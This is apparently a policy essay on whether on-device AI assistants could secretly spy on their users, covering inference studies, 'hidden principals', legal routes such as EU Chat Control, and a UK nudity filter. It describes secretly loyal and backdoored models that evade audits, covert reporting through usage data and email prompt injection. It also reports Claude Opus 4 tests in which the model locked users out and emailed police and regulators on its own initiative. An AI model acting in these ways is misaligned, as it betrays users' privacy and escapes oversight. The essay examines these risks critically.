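The method worked well only when trained on at least 50 photos of the target. It wrongly flagged about 83 in every million photos of other people. Jain and colleagues put the traffic on the main encrypted platforms at 4.5 billion images a day, so a search for one person could produce up to 370,000 false flags daily. The attacker would need to run ordinary face recognition on the flagged images to find the real matches. The researchers accept that an auditor with photos of the target could expose the hidden purpose, but the auditor would have to know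 whom to test for.

Both attacks require expertise and preparation. Hooda and colleagues had to plant 5,000 images to watch one place, and Jain and colleagues had to train a new model for each set of people. An assistant can already recognise places and read names, so changing what it looks for might require only a new instruction.

### Whether the assistant can read enough

Some assistants read only part of what is on a device. Siri AI, for example, examines the screen when the user asks about it, and iPhone users can exclude apps. A careful user could keep a good deal from the assistant.

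These settings protect better against an intruder than against the operator, because the operator's own software enforces them and the operator can change it with an update. An observer may not need full access. As the next experiment shows, ten photos, an address book and a calendar can reveal a person's illness or religion. The argument still holds if its first premise is only that the assistant can read enough to answer the question.

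### What a model can infer from a phone

For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built an app called Priva-See to imitate how they expect advertising companies to use language models. They paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to run it on their own phones. With their permission, the app collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. It prioritised photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and favourites.

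The app sent this data to a university's servers, where two open-weight models from Meta's Llama family looked for sensitive facts about the user. Each participant then rated five inferences. One correctly identified a participant as having ADHD and taking the drug Concerta. In another, a calendar entry for an ultrasound suggested a pregnancy. The model also inferred from organisation names in a contact list that the user belonged to the Mormon church.

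About a quarter of the inferences were about location and 17% were about money. Medical conditions made up 8.5%, religion 4.5% and politics 2.4%. Nearly a quarter referred to "you or someone close to you", so the app also exposed people who had never agreed to take part.

Participants rated 49% of the inferences accurate, 17% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. They rated the remaining 4% neither accurate nor inaccurate. A third of the errors were about income, which a model can get wrong by assuming that someone in a wealthy area is wealthy. In another 12% of the errors, the model attributed a correct fact to the wrong person. For example, it concluded from a photo that one participant rode horses, but the rider was the participant's daughter.

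The ratings may make the models look better than they were. Some inferences, such as one describing a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, would fit many people. The researchers did not check how often strangers would have accepted the same statements about themselves. However, the models dated from 2024, were given little of each phone's data and had about three minutes per person. A current model with access to months of messages would probably do better.

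About one in three such answers would be wrong, which makes them poor evidence against anyone. This is a serious objection to the second premise if the observer needs accurate answers. But an observer who only wants to choose whom to examine more closely can tolerate many errors, and the people wrongly picked out bear the consequences. One participant whose income the model had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate.

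Radway and colleagues also asked participants, before and after, how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their photos, location, calendar and contacts. Comfort fell for all four, most for photos and least for contacts, which few people had wanted to share at the start. In a final optional question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable with sharing. The study had no comparison group, and participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

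Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made someone uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private. Phones currently let users choose whether an app may see their photos or calendar, but don't show them what a model could infer from those.

### The cost of another question

Suppose someone looks at 300 screens a day, each containing 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. A model that reads 1,000 tokens a second would need five minutes to read the day's 300,000 tokens.

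These figures are illustrative, and phones vary widely. At 200 tokens a second, the same work would take 25 minutes. It could still run overnight. Green notes that even the best iPhones do much of their photo processing then, because they are plugged in. For a related task, Priva-See measured an average of 2.73 minutes to produce a participant's five inferences, but it used a cluster with eight data-centre GPUs rather than a phone.

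A second question can take much less time to answer than the first. If the assistant has kept a 50-token summary of each of 300 screens, it needs to read only 15,000 tokens, which takes 15 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. The summaries would lose detail, but an observer could use them to decide which screens to read in full.

The observer would not pay for this computing if it ran on the users' phones, because the users would supply the hardware and electricity. At five minutes per phone, running one question on a million phones would take about 83,000 hours of processing.

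Checking the answers takes more work. Suppose 1,000 of those million people are doing what the operator is asking about. An assistant that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would produce 900 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct, and someone would have to investigate them all. Follow-up questions could shorten the list, but a model that has misread a conversation once may well misread it again.

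The third premise is therefore much stronger for watching a known person than for searching a population. A journalist's assistant could answer "who has she been talking to about the ministry?" every evening, and one official could read the replies. Searching a population takes little work only if the observer acts on the answers without checking them.

### Who could put the question

Operators commonly give an assistant instructions that set its tone and limits. These accompany the user's request, but the user usually can't see them. An operator could add a question about the user to these instructions, and a government might order the operator to do so. A model with a secret loyalty might report on the user without any such instruction.

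An intruder could also use the assistant for surveillance. Meredith Whittaker of Signal warned in Bloomberg's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) that an agent with root access, meaning unrestricted control of the device, "can be hijacked". The intruder would not have to break into each app, because the agent already has access to them.

Other companies' apps may also be able to use the phone's model. Radway and colleagues point out that Apple lets developers build on its on-device model, and that its acceptable-use policy does not explicitly forbid extracting sensitive facts about users. They knew of no Google policy that specifically prohibits this use of Gemini. An app with permission to see someone's photos could use the phone's model to answer questions about them, without the developer paying to run a server.

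The observer could also be someone at home. A partner who knows the phone's PIN can ask the assistant about old messages and read the answer on the screen, so the answer never crosses a network.

The maker of the operating system, the most powerful of these parties, could already spy on the user, so the assistant does not give it access that it could not have had before.

An on-device AI assistant removes much of the work of spying on users. Without one, an operator would have to build software to collect their data, then find people or other software to interpret it. Colleagues might object, and outside researchers might notice. With an assistant, the operator has already built the collection and analysis for legitimate reasons. It would still have to add a question about its users and arrange to receive the answer.

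Green also warns that a government might find such questioning easier to defend than a demand for everyone's messages. Officials could say it protects privacy, since no police officer would look through anyone's papers and the police would learn the answer only if the person had probably broken the law.

Green's claim that it does not matter where the model runs needs some qualification. If requests go to an ordinary server, the operator can add a question there without changing anything on the phone. If the model runs only on the phone, the operator has to get the question onto the phone, where a researcher might find it. Running the model locally can therefore make the question harder to hide, although it does not determine who may question the model.

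### Scam calls and detection without reporting

Critics and defenders of on-device AI argued over the fifth premise in May 2024, when Google announced that a small Gemini model on its phones would listen to calls and warn users about likely scams. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery.

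Several experts warned that the feature could be put to other uses. Lukasz Olejnik welcomed the protection but thought that others could reuse the technology for social surveillance. Michael Veale warned that lawmakers might extend it. *More on Google listening to phone calls*, a message on the Privacy Forum mailing list, argued that governments and courts could order Google to listen for other things, such as the word "abortion", and to notify them.

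Green described a future in which service providers would refuse to carry data without a zero-knowledge proof that it had passed a check. This is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone would not need to report anyone, because a missing proof would be enough to block a message or raise suspicion.

Nadim Kobeissi replied to these warnings in nadim.computer's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). Mail programs have filtered spam on people's own computers for decades, and iPhones sort photos by face and place. Kobeissi argues that such software threatens privacy when it sends its results to someone else without the user's consent. Apple's 2021 system, which Kobeissi had campaigned against, did this by design, but Google's call-scanning feature did not. Kobeissi called Olejnik and Veale's fear of later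 misuse "somewhat reasonable" but wanted evidence that anyone planned such a change.

Google's published terms since then support Kobeissi. The feature now works in 13 countries, and Google announced its extension to Samsung phones in *Staying One Step Ahead*. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off by default and beeps during the call so that the other person knows it is on. The phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it anywhere. Nothing in these terms suggests that Google has added a new target or a way to report users. However, the help page does not mention whether Google learns that a warning has appeared.

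WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which was in limited testing in August 2026, addresses that point. Meta (2026) describes it as an optional model on the phone that checks messages from people outside the user's contacts. Only the recipient sees the warning, and Meta does not learn who received one unless that person reports it. Phones do send counts of warnings, and of what users did about them, to secure servers, which combine the counts from many people and add random noise before Meta receives the totals. This design should prevent Meta from learning anything about an individual.

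Meta also publishes the model's weights so that researchers can check that it detects only scams. The experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that this check could miss a deliberately hidden purpose. A general assistant's weights would reveal even less about its use, because the same model can look for scams, pregnancies or political opinions, depending on its instructions. To offer comparable assurance, the operator would have to disclose the instructions it gives the model and show that nobody can secretly add others.

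Kobeissi is right that detecting something is not the same as reporting it. Radway and colleagues recommend that phones use local models to warn their owners about sensitive new data, such as a photo of a medical bill. The same ability to read and infer would benefit the owner, as long as the warning went to nobody else.

But the separation is harder to maintain in an assistant than in a call scanner that never needs to contact a server. Many assistants send requests to servers, upload usage data and write messages for the user, so they already have several ways to send an answer out. A yes or no needs only one bit and could travel with the usage data the phone already sends, whereas a day's 300 screenshots, at half a megabyte each, would take 150 megabytes.

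## What a hidden principal is

If an operator or a government secretly had an assistant answer questions about its user, the assistant would have a hidden principal. A party is a hidden principal if three conditions hold:

1. The assistant serves that party, whether through its model, its instructions or the software around it.
2. This affects the user's interests, for instance by exposing private information or skewing advice.
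3. Nobody has told the user.

An operator can be an open principal in one respect and a hidden one in another. If it openly stores conversations to improve its product but secretly has the assistant check them for signs of tax fraud, it is a hidden principal only for the check. The second condition rules out trivial cases, such as a phone that sends its maker a count of the assistant's crashes. This serves the maker but hardly matters to the user.

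Having a hidden principal is not always wrong. Police with a warrant to watch a suspected kidnapper through an assistant would be a hidden principal, and many people would approve. The definition also covers only what is hidden from the user. If an operator told Ben everything about the assistant on his phone, the assistant would have no hidden principal, even if it read a message from Ana and she knew nothing about it.

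### What counts as telling the user

Companies usually describe their use of data in their terms of service, which few people read. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed this problem in a June 2009 case against the retailer Sears. Sears had paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also monitored secure sessions on other companies' websites and collected bank statements, prescription records, library loans, and the senders, recipients and subject lines of web-based emails. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a long licence agreement at the end of registration.

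The FTC charged that this was deceptive. The settlement required Sears to destroy the data. If it offered tracking software again, it had to explain prominently, before installation and separately from any licence agreement, what the software would collect and whether a third party would use it.

Raul, McNicholas and colleagues (2009), in *End of the Notice Paradigm?*, objected that Sears had told its customers about the tracking. The invitation mentioned it, the details were on line 75 of an agreement that people could read beforehand, and customers had to tick a box to accept before they got the software. They also said extra notices would give consumers more pages to read. Sears settled, so no court tested these arguments. The FTC later relaxed the order, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Loosens Consent Order Restrictions for Sears*.

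Raul and colleagues are right that people who accept money to be tracked expect some tracking. But someone who installs an assistant to book restaurants doesn't expect any, so a clause in the terms does much less to inform them. The tick box in the Sears case also required the person installing the software to vouch that everyone else who used the computer had agreed, but ticking it does not inform the rest of a family that shares the computer.

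The Sears order suggests a reasonable test of whether an assistant's operator has informed the user. The operator must have explained, before the assistant starts and outside the terms of service, who will receive information, what kind, and for what purpose. A general statement that the company "may share data where the law requires" would fail, because it does not reveal that the assistant is looking for anything. Apple's 2021 plan to detect abuse images would have passed, since Apple announced the purpose and the recipients. If someone had later added protest photos to the list of images to detect, the announcement would not have covered them. Some laws forbid an operator to tell its users about an order it has received, which leaves the users just as uninformed even if the operator would like to tell them.

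### Secret loyalties and their two dimensions

Someone may have deliberately caused the model itself to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls this a secret loyalty. The actor could be a state, a company or an executive at an AI company.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes one form of secret loyalty, in which a model performs better, or ignores its usual limits, when it believes a task comes from its principal. On a phone, such a model might refuse to tell a stranger about the user's health but answer the same question from its principal.

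According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, these loyalties vary along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. A narrow loyalty needs a specific trigger, such as a password. With a broad one, the model checks every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action-space breadth is how freely the model can choose what to do, from taking one fixed action to judging for itself what would help the principal most. The table applies both dimensions to surveillance, with invented examples.

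| | Fixed action | Action of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a document names a certain ministry, the assistant adds a mark to the phone's usage data | When a document names a certain ministry, the assistant decides what else to collect and how to send it |
| **Broad activation** | The assistant judges whether each conversation would interest the principal, and adds the same mark if so | The assistant looks for useful information everywhere, and may also steer the user's decisions |

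In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family to build test models with narrow loyalties. The test models gave unsafe help when a frustrated, anti-establishment user wanted to do something that would benefit the principal or harm the principal's political opponents. Black-box audits with a realistic amount of information could not distinguish these models from ordinary ones.

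Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a model with a broad loyalty has to know who its principal is and what they want, recognise opportunities to serve them, weigh the risk of discovery and choose a suitable action. Kwon thinks such a loyalty is probably harder to create than a fixed response to a trigger.

Surveillance needs only a fixed action, which is to recognise a subject and pass on a result. An assistant already recognises subjects whenever it searches someone's email, and a covert reporter doesn't have to plan or understand its principal's wishes. Kwon also argues that a loyalty meant to win power in the future would almost always have to spread to later models, whereas a reporter is useful from its first day. A possible motive is intelligence collection, which *AI Integrity* (2026) lists among a state's reasons for tampering with a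 model.

Some researchers would not call such a reporter secretly loyal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. It reserves the term for systems that pursue their controllers' interests reliably and flexibly, and excludes models with a few preset abnormal behaviours. That makes sense for its subject, since an AI that helped to stage a coup would have to improvise. But the distinction makes little difference to a user whose messages are leaving the phone. Whoever receives those messages is a hidden principal, whether the model has a loyalty or only a preset behaviour.

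### Where hidden service can sit

A secret loyalty is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppose someone wants to know which users are in contact with journalists. A model with a secret loyalty to that person would be inclined to tell them, even if its instructions never mentioned it. Any company that built a product on the model could inherit the loyalty without knowing it. That company, as the operator, would then be a victim rather than the hidden principal.

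An ordinary model could provide the same service with an extra line in its instructions. The operator can change these without retraining the model, and could give different instructions to different users. In July 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that its answers had moved to the political right. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, traced the shift to a change in Grok's system instructions. That change concerned politics, not surveillance, but it shows how much an operator can alter a model's behavior through instructions alone.

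The surrounding software could spy on the user even if nothing in the model or its instructions was designed for surveillance. The program that gathers data for the assistant could copy a summary or part of the search index and send it elsewhere without changing the answers the user gets.

A later update could add any of these. Until then, the assistant has no hidden principal, but the user depends on the operator's restraint. North Korea has used updates to change phones people had already bought, although it did so openly. Williams and Schiess report in *Project Reveal* that between 2012 and 2014 the authorities pushed users to upgrade to software that blocked unapproved files.

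Hidden surveillance may involve more than one of these places, because a disloyal model cannot send a report without a tool or program that connects it to the outside. Skewed advice needs no such connection, because it goes directly to the user.

### Accidents, hijacking and declared duties

An assistant can harm its user without serving anyone, for instance by sending a medical result to the wrong contact. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a model's hidden motivation from its content. Someone may have inserted the motivation, or training may have produced it by accident, and either kind may or may not be a loyalty. For example, a badly designed reward could teach a model to favour its company's chief executive. The executive would be a hidden principal if nobody told the users, but the model would not have a secret loyalty,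 because nobody intended the favouritism. According to the article, this is less worrying than a deliberate loyalty, since an executive who had not planned it would be more likely to report it.

Malicious text can also turn an assistant against its user, as when a stranger hides a command in an email. The stranger is not a principal, because nothing in the assistant's model, instructions or software favours them. The assistant would obey the same text from anyone, and it normally stops when the text is gone. This distinction becomes less clear if the assistant saves the command in its memory and obeys it for months. The remedy still differs, because the operator of a hijacked assistant usually wants to fix the security flaw, while an operator that is itself the hidden principal wants the assistant to keep serving it.

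An openly declared duty does not meet the third condition. Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with overt ones, such as directives in a company's published specification for its model. They think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but not with loyalties designed to escape notice. Because Apple announced its 2021 plan, for example, critics could study the design and object before any phone had reported anyone.

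### Hard cases

#### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users discovered that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches in response to questions about abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. Grok also used a wider range of sources when asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

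Grok's instructions did not tell it to consult Musk's views. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and said a fix to the underlying model was coming.

If this explanation is correct, Grok had no secret loyalty, because nobody intended the behaviour. Musk may still have been a hidden principal. Grok gave his opinions special weight, so users who wanted an independent answer did not get one, and xAI had not told them to expect this. But he was at most partly hidden, because the Daily Herald reported that Grok displayed the search as part of its reasoning, where attentive users could see it. This display helped users expose the behaviour within days of the model's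 launch.

#### An assistant paid to favour products

Suppose a hotel chain pays an operator to make its assistant recommend the chain's rooms first. No information about the user has to leave the phone, but the user may pay more for a worse room. The chain is an open principal if the assistant labels the recommendation as sponsored, and a hidden one if it doesn't.

When an assistant chooses a room and books it, the user may never see the other options. This makes it less convincing to argue that everybody knows companies advertise and that users should expect some bias in a free product. That argument might be enough for a page of search results, where the user can compare the alternatives.

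#### Parents and employers

An employer that manages its staff's phones could have the assistant report when someone copies confidential files. An employer that explains this when it hands over the phone is an open principal. Disclosing it in one sentence of a handbook that employees signed years earlier is closer to Sears's licence agreement.

Parents have authority over a young child that an employer doesn't have over its staff, and they may be entitled to agree to monitoring on the child's behalf, but that doesn't mean the child knows about it. A parent who secretly has an assistant report on a teenager is a hidden principal, and whether this is justified depends on the child's age and the danger. Apple's planned nudity warning would have avoided this problem by telling a young child beforehand that the parents would get a message.

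#### A model that reports wrongdoing on its own initiative

In May 2025, Anthropic described a different kind of case in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Testers gave the model tools, put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and told it to take initiative. It often acted drastically, for example by locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test, it found falsified data from a drug trial and wrote to US regulators. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

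The regulators were not principals, because they had given no orders and the model had no particular attachment to them. It would have written to someone else about a different kind of wrongdoing. The model was acting on its own idea of what was right, so the case is closer to accidental misalignment than to a secret loyalty.

For the user, though, the result is much the same as with a hidden principal, because private information reaches the authorities without warning. The answer could also change if the operator learned of the tendency and kept it to get the reports. The operator would then be a principal, and a passage in a long technical document would hardly count as telling an ordinary user.

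#### The North Korean phone

In 2025 the BBC examined a phone that the media organisation Daily NK had smuggled out of North Korea. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the phone took a screenshot every five minutes and saved it in a file that the user could see but only the authorities could open.

The phone had no internet access, but the images could still reach the authorities if an inspector took the phone and opened the file. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) describes security agents who stop people in the street to check their smartphones.

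The phone hides the screenshots from the user but not the fact that it takes them. On an earlier phone, Williams and Schiess found an app called Trace Viewer that listed each screenshot with its date and time. Older versions had let users view the screenshots. The researchers consider the app a constant reminder that someone is watching.

The North Korean state is therefore not a hidden principal. It benefits from being visible, since people are more careful when they know they may be watched. Williams and Slavney report that North Koreans avoid talking about the leadership on the phone for fear of informants and wiretaps. A hidden observer, by contrast, wants people to behave as if they were alone. Openness alone does not make surveillance acceptable, least of all where the user cannot refuse it. *Project Reveal* cites a North Korean law that fines people whose phones lack the state's blocking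 software.

### A duty of loyalty to the user

Some legal scholars want more than disclosure. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. A fiduciary is someone whom the law obliges to act in another person's interest. Applied to assistants, the argument has four premises:

1. Users have to entrust an assistant with private information to get much help from it.
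2. They cannot check what the operator does with this information.
3. The operator could gain by using it against them.
4. The law should impose a duty of loyalty on those whom others depend on in this way.

It follows that operators should owe their users such a duty. This would rule out most hidden principals and some open ones. An operator could not excuse every conflict of interest with a notice, just as a lawyer can't represent both sides in a lawsuit merely because the small print mentions it.

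*Loyal Agents* (2026) considers what loyalty would require of a model that deals with other parties on someone's behalf. The model must judge whose interests it represents and who is allowed to have which information. It cannot withhold all information, because it still has to complete the task. The paper treats each disclosure as a harm in itself, since nobody can undo it. Training a model to be loyal in this way could protect a user against the other side in a negotiation, but it offers less protection against the operator, who trains the model and writes its instructions.

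In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. This conflict is sharpest when a company earns its money from advertising. A company that sells phones or subscriptions has more reason to keep its customers' trust, although governments can still pressure it.

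Another objection is that professional loyalty has exceptions. In most US states, a lawyer may reveal a client's secrets to prevent someone's death or serious injury. Doctors often have to report gunshot wounds, certain infections and suspected child abuse. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Someone who wants assistants to report serious crimes could accept the duty of loyalty and ask for the same exceptions.

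These exceptions are public, so a patient can find out about them before speaking. An assistant with equally public exceptions would not have a hidden principal. But its exceptions would cover far more of a person's life. A doctor who must report a gunshot wound does not search patients' homes for guns, and a lawyer knows mainly what the client has chosen to reveal. An assistant may have read every message on the phone, including those the user never meant to discuss with it. For the comparison with a doctor or lawyer to hold, an operator would have to apply any exception only to what users bring to the assistant, not to what it finds in their files.

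## How governments can direct an operator

The law imposes the duties that override a doctor's loyalty to a patient or a lawyer's loyalty to a client. A state can also impose duties on an assistant's operator. It needs to deal with only a few companies, because each can change millions of phones with an update. Some of these duties would make the state one of the assistant's principals.

| Legal route | What the operator does | Would the user know? |
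|---|---|---|
| Mandated scanning | Checks content for a target set by law, then blocks or reports it | The law is public, but a user may never learn of a particular match |
| Pressure to scan voluntarily | Scans by choice, to avoid a penalty or a stricter law | Only if the operator discloses it |
| Secret capability order | Builds or keeps a means of giving data to the authorities | Normally not, because the operator may not reveal the order |
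| Demand for stored data | Hands over what it already holds about someone | Sometimes, often long afterwards |
| Required preinstalled software | Puts an app chosen by the state on every phone | The app is visible, but what it collects may not be |

By the standard of the Sears case, even a public law may leave users uninformed, since few people read regulations.

### The EU's plan to require scanning

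In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse. The proposal, which critics call Chat Control, would have allowed the authorities to order a service to search its users' private messages. It also covered end-to-end encrypted services, where the search would have to happen on the phone.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* ("EU Council apparently wants to use tricks for more surveillance") that both rejected the scanning of encrypted messages, the Council only after years of negotiation.

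Parliament's 2023 position kept compulsory searches, but only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a court's approval. Its negotiators now insist that each search target individual users and look only for known material.

The Council, by contrast, would let companies choose whether to scan private messages. At a meeting on 5 November 2025, no ambassador opposed a Danish plan for the way forward, according to a German diplomatic cable, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025). The negotiating mandate that the governments approved on 26 November keeps duties to assess and reduce risks, orders to remove material and a new EU Centre, but deliberately leaves out compulsory detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

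Parliament and the Council have therefore been arguing about whether services may choose to scan everyone or must scan suspects, as summarised in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* ("Chat Control negotiations enter decisive phase"; Meister, 2026). Parliament's model would search far fewer people, but a suspect would presumably not know about the search while it was happening. If an assistant carried it out, the state would be a hidden principal on that person's phone. The Council's model would let services scan people who are not under suspicion, but everyone could know that their service scans.

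Critics doubted that scanning under the Council's mandate would really be voluntary. Ken Macon, quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), argued that the mandate would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned. The negotiators have since addressed this. After talks on 29 September 2026, Alexandersson (2026) reported in *Chat Control 2* that the text would forbid authorities to use the risk-reduction rules to force "voluntary" scanning. Alexandersson writes for a Swedish group that campaigns against the law, and so had little reason to overstate this concession.

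### The interim law

EU privacy rules protect private messages, so companies need an exemption even to scan them voluntarily. The EU created a temporary one in 2021 and extended it. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026) ("EU agrees on Chat Control"), and the EU revived it in July.

Fazi (2026) reports in *EU Chat Control extension is an insult to democracy* that the text passed in Parliament even though 314 members voted to reject it and 276 supported it. This is probably because Parliament can reject a text at second reading only with a majority of all its members, including those who are absent or abstain. Parliament has about 720 seats, so 314 votes would not have been enough.

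The new law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, valid until 3 April 2028. It lets companies check messages for child abuse material without waiting for an order, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently run such scans. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan must publish their number of hits and error rates, Alexandersson notes. Those figures could help settle how often the scanners are wrong.

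### The talks of late 2026

By June 2026, the three EU institutions had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law as well. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), cites leaked documents for this and warns that the final text could still differ. France's representative described the exclusion as a concession by the governments to Parliament.

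Most of the remaining dispute concerns unencrypted messages. A German cable of 18 November recorded that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary insisted on including grooming.

The September talks had failed over who could be searched. Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed "search plans". In Alexandersson's account, these would have let authorities demand searches of private messages without suspicion, for a limited period at a time. Parliament's negotiators refused. Alexandersson reported in October that the Irish presidency had acknowledged, in its note on the talks, that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. In November the presidency considered bypassing the negotiators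 and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups. According to the French outlet *Contexte*, Ireland denied having contacted them.

A leaked Irish text then reopened the question of encryption. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* ("Civil society warns of expanding surveillance") (Reuter, 2026) reports that the text would remove the voluntary scanning rules' explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The change would not oblige Apple or Meta to scan anyone's phone, but a company under pressure to do so could no longer cite that protection as a reason to refuse.

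The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to consider a new mandate. Reuter reported the meeting that afternoon but did not mention a decision. According to BriefTea's 6 December news digest, *Eu chat control laws move toward permanent private message scanning*, the final round of talks was still due on 8 December. The digest also relays Fazi's account of a leaked draft that would let an independent administrative authority, rather than a court, order scans of all users' messages.

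If the talks fail, the interim law will remain in force until April 2028. Alexandersson cites an unnamed source in Brussels who says that Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January, does not intend to put any effort into the file. The source also says that governments are discussing whether to abandon the wider law if they can make voluntary scanning permanent.

### The dispute over scanning everyone

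Supporters of broad voluntary scanning argue that limiting it to suspects would leave many victims undiscovered, since the police often learn of a suspect only through a company's report. Lists of known images also miss new abuse. The European children's network Eurochild has promoted a statement in which a coalition of child-protection groups calls for a permanent legal basis covering every form of abuse, including grooming. The Commission also says that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching throughout the EU.

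In November, Spain's representative cited a Spanish organisation that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This suggests that TikTok was missing a lot. But most TikTok videos are public, so the example is weaker evidence for searching private messages.

Opponents object to searching people without suspicion, even if companies do it voluntarily. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, expects the courts to strike down any text that permits mass surveillance. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, wants a judge to approve each search, with protection for lawyers' communications. Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the regulation.

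Critics also point to false alarms. Fazi (2026) cites a Swiss federal police estimate that about 80% of machine-flagged content is not illegal. That is a serious drawback, but Fazi does not break this figure down into matches with known images and classifier predictions.

Figures on what broader scanning adds would make the disagreement easier to judge. The case for searching for new images and grooming would be much stronger if those searches identified many children whom known-image matching had missed. The objection that the state needs a reason to search someone would still stand.

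### Nude images on British phones

On 8 June 2026 the British government began negotiating with Apple and Google, asking them to make it impossible for children to take, send or view nude images on their devices. On 9 September it said that the companies had made progress but not enough, and that it would prepare legislation.

According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the law would require devices to block nude images in all their features, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter would be on by default, and only adults who had passed a robust age check could take, view or send such images. The government will reconsider whether it needs the law if companies build the protection themselves, so the announcement puts pressure on them to act voluntarily.

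A teenager's photo would be new, so the device would need a classifier that recognises nudity. To cover every app, including encrypted messengers, the classifier would probably have to run in the operating system.

None of the government's principles calls for a report to the company, the parents or the police, so a filter that only blocked images would not be client-side scanning as defined here. The state would be an open principal, since it would announce the target and the consequence.

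The government bases its case on the harm that can follow when children take sexual images of themselves. In 2024, 91% of the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of online child sexual abuse contained images that children had made themselves, often because someone had groomed or threatened them. The foundation's Report Remove service received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Unlike detection after an image has spread, a filter that stops a child from taking the picture would leave the extortionist with nothing to threaten the child with.

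The loss of privacy would fall largely on adults, who would have to prove their age or accept a filter on their own camera and messages. Depending on the method, the age check could create a record of who had asked to unlock nude images. The classifier would also make mistakes, such as blocking a photo of a rash that someone wanted to send to a doctor.

Once every phone had a compulsory classifier covering every app, a fairly small technical change would let the state demand reports later, though it would still need a legal basis. The plan's most important safeguard is therefore that it has no reporting channel, and the UK Parliament could write this into the law by forbidding one.

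Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. When the bill was before the House of Lords, a minister said that Ofcom could use this power only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

### The secret notice to Apple

Britain can also give a company secret orders. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the means of complying with later warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. It does not by itself require the company to hand over anyone's data. The company must not disclose the notice's existence without permission.

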